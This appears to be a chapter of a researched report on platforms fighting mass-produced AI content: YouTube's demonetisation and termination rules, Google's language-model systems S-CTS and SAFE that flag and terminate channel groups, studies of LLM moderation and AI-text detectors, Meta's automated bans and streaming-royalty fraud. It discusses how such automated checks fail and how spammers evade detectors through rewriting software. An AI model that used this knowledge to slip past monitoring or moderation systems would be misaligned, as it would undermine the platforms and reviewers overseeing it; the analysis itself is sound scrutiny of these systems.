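The main test is whether a channel's videos differ enough from one another, although the rule's new name suggests a ban on fakes. A channel can open every video the same way as long as the substance varies. It can't earn money from slideshows with little commentary, even if someone assembles them by hand, or from AI videos built on generic templates. Using AI to tell a different story every week doesn't break the rule.

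YouTube applies the rule to whole channels, much as Panda scored whole sites. Its reviewers can't watch everything, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those that account for most of its watch time. Suppose a creator with 300 varied videos adds 40 template-made clips, and the clips become her most viewed videos. The reviewers might watch mostly those clips, and she could lose the income from all 340 videos.

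In July 2026 YouTube rewrote its guidance on inauthentic content again. The guidance now lists generic or repetitive videos, "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, and AI personas that pose as experts on subjects such as health, law or finance. A spokesperson said the rules had not changed, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the June version, which didn't mention AI experts. An AI doctor who gave different advice in each video would not obviously have counted as repetitive. If YouTube was already demonetising such channels under this rule, their owners could not have learned that from reading it.

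### Losing the income or losing the channel

A clause in YouTube's *Spam Policy* forbids using AI or other automated tools to flood the site with similar videos. Its example is a channel that combines the same music, repetitive AI images and AI-written scripts in video after video. Penalties range from a warning to termination.

| | Demonetisation for inauthentic content | Termination for spam |
|---|---|---|
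| Videos and subscribers | The owner keeps them | The owner loses them |
| Advertising income | Stops for the whole channel | Stops |
| Appeal | Some owners get 7 days before payments stop | Up to a year after termination |
| Way back | Reapply, usually after 90 days | No new channel, with few exceptions |

Search Engine Journal reports that the exceptions come from a pilot programme that lets some creators start again more than a year after termination, without their old videos or subscribers.

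YouTube's example of spam would also break its rule on inauthentic content. Neither policy sets the number of videos, or the degree of similarity, at which YouTube will terminate a channel rather than demonetise it, so an owner can't predict which penalty to expect.

The choice between demonetising and terminating a channel matters because a demonetised channel can still earn money from other sources. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel that had drawn two billion views with clips of cute pets defeating wild animals. Its profile carried what looked like an affiliate link to Coupang, a large online retailer. Demonetisation would not stop any commissions from that link, but termination would remove both the link and the audience.

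### Sixteen of the top hundred

In his annual letter in January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality AI video a priority for the year. He promised to build on the systems YouTube already used against spam and clickbait (Tubefilter, 2026), but the pledge contained no target. He also warned against prejudging odd new formats, since people had once found it strange to watch others play video games.

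In October 2025, Kapwing's staff went through the 100 top trending channels in every country and picked out those they considered "AI slop". Early in 2026, they rechecked the 100 of these with the most subscribers and found that 16 had disappeared or were empty. According to Net Influencer, the 16 had a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Kapwing put their combined income at about $9.8 million a year, which is the midpoint of estimates by Social Blade, a statistics site, and assumes that the channels were earning from their views.

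YouTube left up 84% of the largest AI channels, or at most 82% if Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* is right that at least 18 were removed. Several AI channels were still among the 50 most watched in the world in Tubefilter's latest chart.

YouTube may not have removed all 16 channels. Eleven no longer existed, but the other five had only lost their videos, which their owners may have deleted. But Finviz reported that a YouTube spokesperson cited the spam rules when asked about the removals, and channels with millions of subscribers seldom disappear by chance. Kapwing sells video-editing software and benefits from attention to the subject. It also did not compare these channels with similar ones that don't use AI.

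A list of the most-subscribed channels also leaves out smaller ones. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a network of more than two dozen channels that mimicked news reports with AI presenters and sometimes invented events. Together they had nearly two billion views but only about two million subscribers, or some 80,000 per channel, so YouTube could have removed every channel on Kapwing's removal list without affecting this network. The network had about 1,000 views per subscriber, compared with 135 for the channels on Kapwing's list.

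### Creators who stay off camera

Many people make videos without showing their faces, for example by narrating over maps or drawings. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints that YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts who appear on camera, at the expense of human-made "faceless" channels. This would be a form of demotion, but the complaints include no figures on how many channels lost viewers or how much of the loss the crackdown caused.

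YouTube's written rules make the worry plausible. A separate rule, on reused content, lets channels earn money from other people's material if the creator appears on screen or explains what they added. If reviewers can't clearly tell who made the videos, the whole channel may lose its income. Reviewers can quickly see that a person was involved when the creator's face is shown, so a narrator who stays off camera has to provide other evidence.

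YouTube could check for this bias by comparing how views changed for channels with and without a visible host, using only channels it knows people made. Channels on the same subject would make the best pairs, because a decline in interest in that subject would affect both.

### Appeals that failed in minutes

In November 2025, owners of channels terminated for spam complained that YouTube had rejected their appeals almost immediately. Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, said his rejection took five minutes, according to PPC Land. YouTube's support account had told another creator that month that staff reviewed appeals manually. The essayist rawveg, in *Convicted in Five Minutes*, argues that a five-minute rejection is incompatible with manual review, since nobody could assess hundreds of videos in that time.

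The speed of the replies is good reason to suspect that no person was involved, but it doesn't prove it. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to recognise an obvious spam channel, and somebody may have studied the channel before YouTube terminated it. Some quick replies may have been to repeat appeals, which YouTube says it handles automatically (though Creator Handbook reports that each termination allows only one appeal). But none of this explains how a reviewer could have weighed a creator's argument that his videos were original.

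On 13 November YouTube said its support and safety teams had looked at hundreds of complaints on social media and rechecked the channels behind them. It said the teams had upheld the vast majority of terminations, reversed "a handful" and found no bugs, PPC Land reports. YouTube also said it used a mixture of automation and human review.

If "a handful" means 5 and "hundreds" means 300, YouTube had been wrong in 1.7% of these cases. Wrongly penalised owners have more reason than spammers to complain in public, so a low error rate among complainers would suggest an even lower one overall. But this holds only if the recheck was reliable, and YouTube reviewed its own decisions without showing outsiders the evidence.

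Only a few mistakes are well established. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* describes how YouTube terminated the channel of Enderman, a technology YouTuber, after wrongly linking it to another channel, and later reinstated him. YouTube has also admitted the handful of reversals but has not named the channels. Josh's complaint remains unverified. So does that of a creator whom the support team told on 11 November that his channel was back. Hours later, the team wrote that after another check the channel would "remain terminated". PPC Land saw screenshots of both messages, which confirm that YouTube changed its answer but not which answer was right.

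YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025 for all reasons, Creator Handbook reports, but it did not say what share it reversed on appeal. Even if only one in a thousand was a mistake, that would be 12,000 channels. (The next section describes an automated system that terminated 130,000.)

### Hiring a face

YouTube forbids the owner of a terminated channel from opening another. To enforce this, it has to recognise the owner under a new name, and as Enderman's case shows, the attempt can hurt someone else. There is no public count of how many operators of the 16 channels Kapwing listed have returned.

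There is better evidence of a format that suits the new conditions. In September 2026, Semafor exposed a business that paid actors to pose as independent political commentators and read scripts written with AI. Tani and Massara (2026) report in *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* that YouTube then terminated 20 channels for spam: the 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones. The operators had not necessarily lost AI channels before, so this may be a new business rather than a comeback.

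Hiring an actor makes a video look more authentic to viewers and reviewers, but costs more than using an AI presenter. If an AI presenter costs $1 per video and an actor costs $50, a video that earns $4 per 1,000 views needs 250 views to cover the AI presenter and 12,500 to cover the actor. Rules that push spammers towards actors would therefore stop some spammers, though not those whose videos reach a large partisan audience. Less encouragingly, YouTube closed these channels only after journalists had given it a list.

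### An AI content mill claims a folk song

As the section on link spam described, rivals could try to turn Google's penalties against an honest site. Copyright claims can be misused in a similar way on YouTube. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes how Samantha Shokin recorded 50 seconds of a Bulgarian folk song, "Bre Petrunko", during the pandemic. Her video had 125,000 views when it disappeared from YouTube in October 2026 because a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright.

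Media Nov told 404 Media, which published Gault's report, that it runs 500 YouTube channels. The channels 404 Media examined paired AI images with repetitive electronic music. According to its website, the company's origins go back to 1996, but the Irish company register dates it to October 2025. The site also advertises automated takedown requests and AI that recognises a client's music. Software therefore probably produced the claim against Shokin, though Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had matched her recording.

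Shokin sent YouTube two counter-notifications, the formal objections US law allows. Once a platform accepts one, the claimant has ten business days to show it has gone to court, or the video goes back up. YouTube rejected both because it could not tell whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. The ten-day period never began, so Media Nov did not have to choose between suing her and giving up.

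Media Nov dropped its copyright claim after 404 Media contacted the company. It first asked Shokin to prove that the recording was hers, then withdrew the claim within minutes, saying that the video had not "received views", according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). YouTube restored the video about a day later. Media Nov still maintained that it held certain rights connected with Philip Koutev's 1963 arrangement of the song. The traditional song is in the public domain, but an arrangement can have its own copyright, and no court has examined Media Nov's claim.

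In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the removal requests filed through its public web form probably made a false claim of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals, or about 267,000, which implies about 2.7 million removals in all. These figures come from YouTube's transparency report, as cited in Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). It is unclear whether Media Nov used the web form. According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), another folk musician, Murphy Campbell, faced claims through Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads to registered works. The songs had been in the public domain for more than a century.

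A company with the right software can make a false claim with almost no effort, while the musician has to find her old files and persuade somebody to look at them. A rule that removes AI videos does not change this imbalance. YouTube could reduce it by penalizing false claimants, for example by suspending access to its copyright tools for companies that repeatedly withdraw claims when challenged.

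### Asking viewers what looks like AI

In June 2026 YouTube was testing a survey that asked viewers to rate how much a video felt like "AI slop" on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about how accurate the answers would be and a suspicion that Google might use them to train its own video models.

Viewers can judge better than a classifier whether a video was worth their time, but they are less well placed to tell who made it. Asking more viewers would cancel out random errors but not shared biases. If most viewers assume that a flat voice over stock footage is AI, a large poll will wrongly label a human narrator who uses that style and never appears on screen.

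YouTube could avoid much of this by asking only whether the video was repetitive or disappointing, which is closer to what its rule forbids. It could also publish a comparison of the ratings of known human and known AI channels before letting the answers affect any channel's reach.

### Thirty days to clean up

In October 2026, YouTube began testing an alternative to immediately terminating channels for spam. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that YouTube instead locks eligible channels for 30 days. During the lock, the owner can't upload videos or post comments, but they can edit or delete the offending videos and ask YouTube to review the result. They can also appeal, or delete everything. If they do nothing, YouTube terminates the channel.

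Oberoi (2026) reports in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* that, under YouTube's test, an owner who deletes all his videos unlocks the channel at once and keeps his subscribers, handle and place in the partner programme. For an honest creator who made a few bad decisions, this is clearly better than losing the whole channel. He still has to work out which videos YouTube objects to, much like the site owners who tried to guess which pages Google found unhelpful.

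Deleting every video costs a spammer far less than it costs someone who makes videos by hand. Replacing 400 AI videos at $1 each costs $400, while replacing 400 handmade videos at $200 each costs $80,000. The new option also lets the spammer keep the channel's audience, which AI can't cheaply replace. How much this helps spammers depends on which channels are eligible, which YouTube has not specified in detail, and on whether YouTube offers the full wipe more than once.

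The option could also make errors harder to see. If YouTube wrongly locked 200 channels and every owner won an appeal, it would record 200 reversals. If 150 of those owners instead deleted some harmless videos to be safe, it would record only 50, although it had made the same number of mistakes. An empty channel, which Kapwing counted as a removal in January, might also now belong to an operator who is about to start uploading again.

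## Language models as enforcers: Google's system for terminating groups of channels

Someone who mass-produces AI videos can run many channels at once, so they lose little when YouTube closes one. In 2026, Google researchers described the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which looks for groups of channels that seem to have the same operator and terminates the whole group. Wang and colleagues had recommended a similar approach against sellers of counterfeit handbags in 2014. S-CTS adds a language model that makes many of the decisions.

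The researchers published a paper and two abstracts about S-CTS, all titled *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They refer to an "online video platform" and never name YouTube. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* advises readers to treat the work as published research, because Google does not always confirm where such systems run.

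### From a group of channels to a verdict

The full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes two classifiers. The first groups accounts that probably belong to one person or program, using data that only Google has. The second scores whether a channel's content looks synthetic and repetitive. S-CTS acts on a group only if the first classifier is confident that the channels are related and the share of them with similar synthetic content reaches a threshold, which the researchers don't disclose.

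The second classifier works in two steps. One model condenses a channel's images, sound and transcripts into a short text, and a large language model then classifies the channel from that text. Processing a summary takes much less computation than analysing hours of video, but the language model can't use anything that the summary leaves out. If the summary of a history channel includes the episodes' identical format but omits the narrator's original research, the channel may look like spam.

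Google adapts the language model to the task with low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of the model contains a table of 4,000 × 4,000 numbers. Ordinary retraining could change all 16 million. Low-rank adaptation leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin tables, say 4,000 × 8 and 8 × 4,000, then adds their product to the original. The thin tables contain only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many, so engineers can retrain the model quickly when spammers switch to a new video generator. They also use software to improve the model's written instructions, which is faster still.

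S-CTS automatically penalises a channel if the language model's score is above a high threshold, and automatically approves it if the model classifies it as acceptable with high confidence. Human reviewers get the uncertain cases. The model's decisions expire after a time so that Google doesn't penalise anyone on outdated evidence.

Mathur and colleagues report these results for the language model:

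| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Penalty | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| AI-generated sexual content | Penalty | 95% | 68% |
| AI-generated sexual content | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

For approvals, precision is the share of approved channels that deserved approval, and recall is the share of acceptable channels that the model approved. In the child-safety category, precision was 72%, so 28% of automatic approvals were wrong. For every 100 acceptable channels, the model would approve 95, along with 37 that it should have stopped. Those 37 would skip human review, although Google's other child-safety systems might still catch them. The researchers explain that they set high thresholds for penalties to protect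 legitimate creators who use AI, but they don't discuss the 72% precision for approvals.

### Three accounts of one system

The two abstracts are by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), who give the number of terminations, and Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), who don't.

| | Abstract with terminations | Other abstract | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Deployed at a major video platform | Tested on an evaluation dataset | "Test data", but also six months of operational results |
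| Scale | 50,000 groups and 130,000 channels terminated in six months | 16,250 candidate channels a week | No count |
| Errors | No figure | Under 0.05% false positives | Under 1% overturned |
| Work saved | About 83 hours of human review | Over 1,100 hours a week | Content reviews take half as long |

The researchers don't explain why the full paper omits the counts or why only one abstract calls the system deployed. If the counts are right and the platform is YouTube, S-CTS accounted for only about 2% of terminations, since YouTube closed about 12 million channels in 2025.

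The 83 hours saved are hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't specify a period. According to the abstract, S-CTS also halved human reviews. If the savings covered the whole six months, reviewers would have spent only another 83 hours on the remaining work, or six seconds for each of the 50,000 groups. The figure is more likely to be daily or weekly.

### How many of the 130,000 were wrong?

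The paper doesn't specify whether the overturn rate covers all 130,000 terminations or only those that owners appealed. If it covers all of them, a rate of 1% would mean that Google reversed 1,300. If it covers only appeals, and 10,000 owners appealed, a rate under 1% would mean that Google restored fewer than 100 channels.

If S-CTS has a precision of 95%, it wrongly terminated about 6,500 of the 130,000 channels, a higher error rate than the overturn rate. The two figures can both be correct, because some owners don't appeal and some appeals fail. If 30% of the owners of those 6,500 channels appealed and 60% of those won, Google would have restored 1,170 channels, or 0.9% of all terminations. The other 5,330 wrongful terminations would not count as overturned.

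The 6,500 isn't a reliable estimate either. The 95% applies to the language model's automatic penalties in two categories of content, and the test data may have a different mix of good and bad channels than the live site. Some terminations presumably followed human review. Most importantly, the model judges channels one at a time, while S-CTS terminates them in groups.

Judging channels as a group can prevent mistakes, but it helps less if the model tends to make the same mistake about every channel in the group. Suppose a family runs three honest channels, the model has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, and S-CTS terminates the group if the model flags at least two. If the errors were independent, the family would have a 0.12% chance of losing its channels. If the model always flagged all three or none, the chance would be 2%, about 17 times as high. The channels may share a narrator,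 a template and an editing program, so whatever misleads the model about one will probably mislead it about the others.

Grouping can also cause mistakes that the content classifier's precision doesn't measure. If three spam channels share an office with one legitimate channel, the model could classify all four correctly and S-CTS could still terminate the legitimate one. YouTube made this kind of linking error when it terminated Enderman's channel. Fstoppers reports that Jim Louderback, who writes a newsletter about online creators, worries that a legitimate media company may run its channels so efficiently that they look like a spam network.

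Mathur and colleagues argue that focusing on groups protects individual creators who experiment with AI. This is less reassuring given that the groups averaged only 2.6 channels, because many ordinary creators have a second channel. If every group had at least two channels, at least 40% had exactly two.

The false-positive rate of under 0.05% implies far fewer errors. S-CTS terminated 130,000 channels in six months, or about 5,000 a week. If it chose them from 16,250 candidates a week, it left about 11,250 in place, and 0.05% of those is fewer than six a week, or roughly 150 in six months. This estimate combines figures from two abstracts that may cover different periods. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the table. A classifier with 95% precision and 83% recall has a false-positive rate that low only if about 1% of candidates break the rule, which is unlikely when another classifier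 has already flagged them as suspicious. The researchers may have calculated the rate for whole groups, or for all results after human review.

Google's figures are therefore consistent with anywhere from about 150 to 6,500 or more wrongful terminations. A random audit could narrow this range.

### SAFE, an automated investigator

Some spam networks vary their videos enough that S-CTS may not recognise their channels as a group. Google has built a companion system for such cases, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), which Mathur, Zhao and colleagues describe in *The Synthetic Gap*. SAFE divides an investigation among several AI agents. One examines how the channels are related, another how they behave and a third what they publish. A root agent assigns the work, checks their findings and decides whether the group is a coordinated attack.

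SAFE writes a summary of its evidence, which gives a human analyst more to check than a score does. The agent that studies content also looks for violations of the "spirit" of a policy. This makes it harder to evade the rules by exploiting their exact wording, but SAFE may also flag a channel whose owner has followed every published rule. Google could use such findings to rewrite the rule before penalising channels, and the researchers want SAFE to identify gaps in policy for further review.

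The paper lists measures of success, such as agreement with human analysts, newly discovered kinds of abuse and time saved, but reports no values for any of them. In the published abstract, Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention "early deployment results" that show faster investigations, but they give no numbers there either. Even a high rate of agreement would need careful interpretation, because an analyst who has read SAFE's summary before deciding is more likely to agree with it than one who starts from the raw evidence.

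### How well language models apply a rule

Outside researchers can't test S-CTS or SAFE, but they have tested language models on similar tasks. The closest test is in *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026), for which Naveed, Pervez and colleagues collected 2,843 YouTube videos from eight countries. Trained annotators watched the videos and judged about half of the thumbnails misleading. The language models got the thumbnail, the subtitles and a written description of each video, much as the model in S-CTS gets a summary.

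The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 93.8% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 97.8% of the misleading thumbnails but also flagged 28.5% of the honest ones. These models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. The bigger problem for a platform is the base rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 thumbnails are misleading. At the rates in the study, Claude would flag 470 of them along with about 656 honest ones, so 42% of its flags would be correct. For Gemini, the figure would be 15%.

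Five people given the same limited material as the models were right only 71.6% of the time. The correct answers came from people who watched the videos, so this result doesn't show that the models beat human reviewers who do the same. Naveed and colleagues also dropped every video on which their annotators disagreed, which made the test easier.

Accuracy varied by country. With simple instructions, Claude was over 93% accurate in some countries but closer to 80% in Italy, Brazil and Pakistan. When the researchers gave it two examples similar to each video, the gap shrank from over 13 percentage points to under three. A platform could do the same, but someone would have to collect and label good examples for every country.

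A model can also get most answers right without applying the rule it was given. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models the same texts under different rules. One rule forbade harmful intent, and another forbade usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the first rule but not the second, because it contains no instructions. One model, Llama 3.1, flagged the question under both rules.

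On ordinary benchmarks, which combine several rules into one label, GPT-5.2 was right 76% to 91% of the time. For texts that broke only one of the two rules, it got both answers right in 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from another language model's ratings, but a majority of human annotators agreed with 84% of those answers for the intent rule and 98% for the instructions rule.

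In AI video, this failure could lead a model meant to detect repetition to flag synthetic voices instead. It would then penalise honest creators who use AI narration, but could still score well on a test set in which most of the synthetic voices belong to spammers.

Clearer definitions may help less than one would hope. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose ones.

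When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to the prompt, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions. A platform that uses a language model to explain its penalties might therefore send creators a convincing reason that had little to do with the decision. The study used fairly old models, some of which could only label a post as harmful or not, so the researchers had to infer whether those models had recognised a reclaimed slur.

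### An audit that outsiders could carry out

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so researchers can audit them properly. Its automated labels come from image classifiers with fixed thresholds, not language models. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 and another 1,000 chosen at random.

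The researchers agreed with 90.3% of the labels that Bluesky mostly applied automatically and 75.5% of those that mostly involved people. Bluesky typically labelled pornography within seconds but took over eight days to label a post as rude. Its human moderators had the harder job, though, because they dealt with insults and threats. They could also read the conversation around a reply, while the researchers judged each post in isolation.

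In the random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers considered 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled only six of them, a recall of 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 41%. In a separate check, they found 36 unsafe posts that Bluesky's system had missed. The image classifier had given 22 of them fairly high scores that fell short of the threshold. Google also has to choose where to set the thresholds for S-CTS. High thresholds protect honest creators, but at 68% recall, nearly a third of the rule-breaking sexual content escapes an automatic penalty.

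### Stack Overflow and the AI-text detectors

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, because people could produce them in bulk and they often looked right when they were wrong. Volunteer moderators deleted answers and suspended users. In May 2023 the company behind the site told them to stop in most cases, arguing that detection tools raised too many false alarms. Many moderators went on strike in June, objecting that they didn't rely on detectors alone and that the company's private instructions went further than its public policy. The strike ended in August after negotiations.

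The company had good reason to distrust the detectors of the time. In a 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of the English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language exam, but almost none by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the exam essays. These tools tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

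According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Many posts and comments are shorter than that, so this gap could matter more to a social network than to a school. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, for whom the evidence is still anecdotal.

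More recently, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged as AI-generated ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen threshold for this kind of writing, but a platform that used its default setting would make the same errors.

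Park and colleagues also compared each human-written text with a version that a professional editor had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, so style affects the results even when the author and subject stay the same. The texts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and the 13 detectors didn't include the leading commercial products.

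Those products make far fewer mistakes on purely human writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that only one tool, Pangram, could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. According to BFI's 2025 summary of the study, open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its rival GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. In the largest test, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from before ChatGPT, and it flagged two of them.

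Human writing polished by AI is much harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A non-native speaker who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar could easily be flagged too. The study also found that fewer than 4% of AI-written texts remained detectable after software rewrote them to seem human, so a determined spammer can evade detection with software that an honest writer may not think to use.

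A detector's error rate depends partly on what a platform counts as a positive result. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as human, AI or mixed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence results as AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed results as AI. A good detector can help a platform decide which accounts to examine, but suspending people on its results alone would repeat Stack Overflow's problem, even with better software.

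### Automated bans at Meta

Meta has moved faster than most companies to replace human reviewers. By June 2026, language models were handling about half of its review requests, and it aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

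Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Neither figure is the models' actual error rate. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the models would make 87. But if cheaper reviews led Meta to examine twice as many cases, the models would make 174 mistakes, harming more users despite the lower error rate.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that documented some of the mistakes. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged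 child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans the Times asked about. The bans show what happens when an appeal fails to correct an automated mistake, but if Meta is right, they are not evidence that language models are worse. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, also has "due process concerns" about the company's account bans, as Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

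A different kind of automation caused another mistake. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said that a tool built on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that this activity triggered a security system. If Meta's explanation is right, no language model judged the coalition's posts. Most users can't tell which system banned them, so complaints about "AI bans" probably mix several kinds of error.

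In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before the October election. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors argued that the errors had varied by candidate and that this weakened Meta's explanation. The electoral court has not yet decided whether to fine Meta. The Hansons waited a week for a refusal, whereas Meta told the court that its measures included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

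### When one machine checks another

There is a strong case for automating enforcement against mass-produced videos. A spammer who uploads hundreds of AI videos a day can earn back his costs before a human reviewer gets through the queue. Mathur and colleagues report that S-CTS took 32% less time than people to validate a group of channels. It also terminates related channels together, so the operator can't move his audience from one to the next.

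A single model should also be more consistent than a thousand reviewers with different habits, but this is not guaranteed, because earlier research cited by Chance and Chang found that a prompt's capitalisation and punctuation affected a model's performance. When engineers find a mistake, they can correct it everywhere. If they find that the model confuses whispered narration with synthetic speech, they can recheck every terminated channel that has whispered narration. With human reviewers, they would have to find each bad decision separately.

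The same consistency makes undiscovered mistakes worse. If one human reviewer in twenty dislikes whispered narration, a creator who whispers will usually be judged fairly, but a model with the same bias will penalize her and everyone else with her style every time. Opening a new channel wouldn't help her, even if the rules allowed it.

Appeals can reliably catch such errors only if the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the original judge. Suppose a platform wrongly terminates 1,000 channels and every owner appeals. An independent reviewer who misjudges 10% of cases would restore 900 of them. If a language model similar to the first one decided the appeals instead, repeating its mistake in 700 cases and misjudging 10% of the other 300, it would restore only 270. Suppose the platform also rightly terminated 19,000 other channels and restored none of them. It would then overturn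 4.5% of all its terminations with the independent reviewer and 1.35% with the model, so the worse appeals process would make the original decisions look more accurate.

The S-CTS paper doesn't say whether people or software decided the appeals behind its overturn rate of under 1%. Even where EU law requires a person to take part, a reviewer who sees only the model's summary and has a minute to approve it may add little. An appeal is more independent if the reviewer starts without seeing the model's verdict and considers evidence the model never had, such as project files, raw recordings or an explanation of why two channels share an address.

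## Limiting reach, pay and volume: music streaming, preprints and a network of AI agents

A platform that terminates channels must first decide which ones are spam. Music streaming services, a server for scientific papers and a social network for AI agents have tried other measures against floods of AI-made material, limiting how widely it spread, what it earned or how much one account could submit.

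### How fake listeners earn real money

Most streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool. In simplified form, a service sets aside part of its monthly income and divides it according to plays:

payment for a track = pool × plays of that track ÷ all plays

If the royalty pool is $1 million and there are 250 million plays, each play earns 0.4 cents, no matter who listened. If a play counts after 30 seconds, a program that plays music around the clock on one $11-a-month account can produce 86,400 plays in 30 days, worth about $346. The account brings in only $11 for the service, so nearly all of that money comes out of other musicians' royalties.

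A song with 86,400 plays from a single account would be easy to spot. If the operator spreads those plays over 1,000 tracks, each gets about 86, which is plausible for an unknown band. Someone used to have to record all those tracks, but AI can now generate them cheaply, so mass uploads help to hide faked plays. An uploader can also post 10,000 tracks without using bots and hope that recommendations bring real listeners to a few of them.

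### Half of the uploads, little of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to its October announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.3% of all plays.

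Deezer considers it evident that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, but the figures don't establish this because they count plays, not uploaders. Bots could account for 85% of the plays by heavily streaming 1,000 of a day's 90,000 tracks, even if hobbyists had made the other 89,000.

Since 2025, Deezer has labelled AI music and kept it out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks, or about 69,000 a day. It also withholds royalties for plays it identifies as manipulated.

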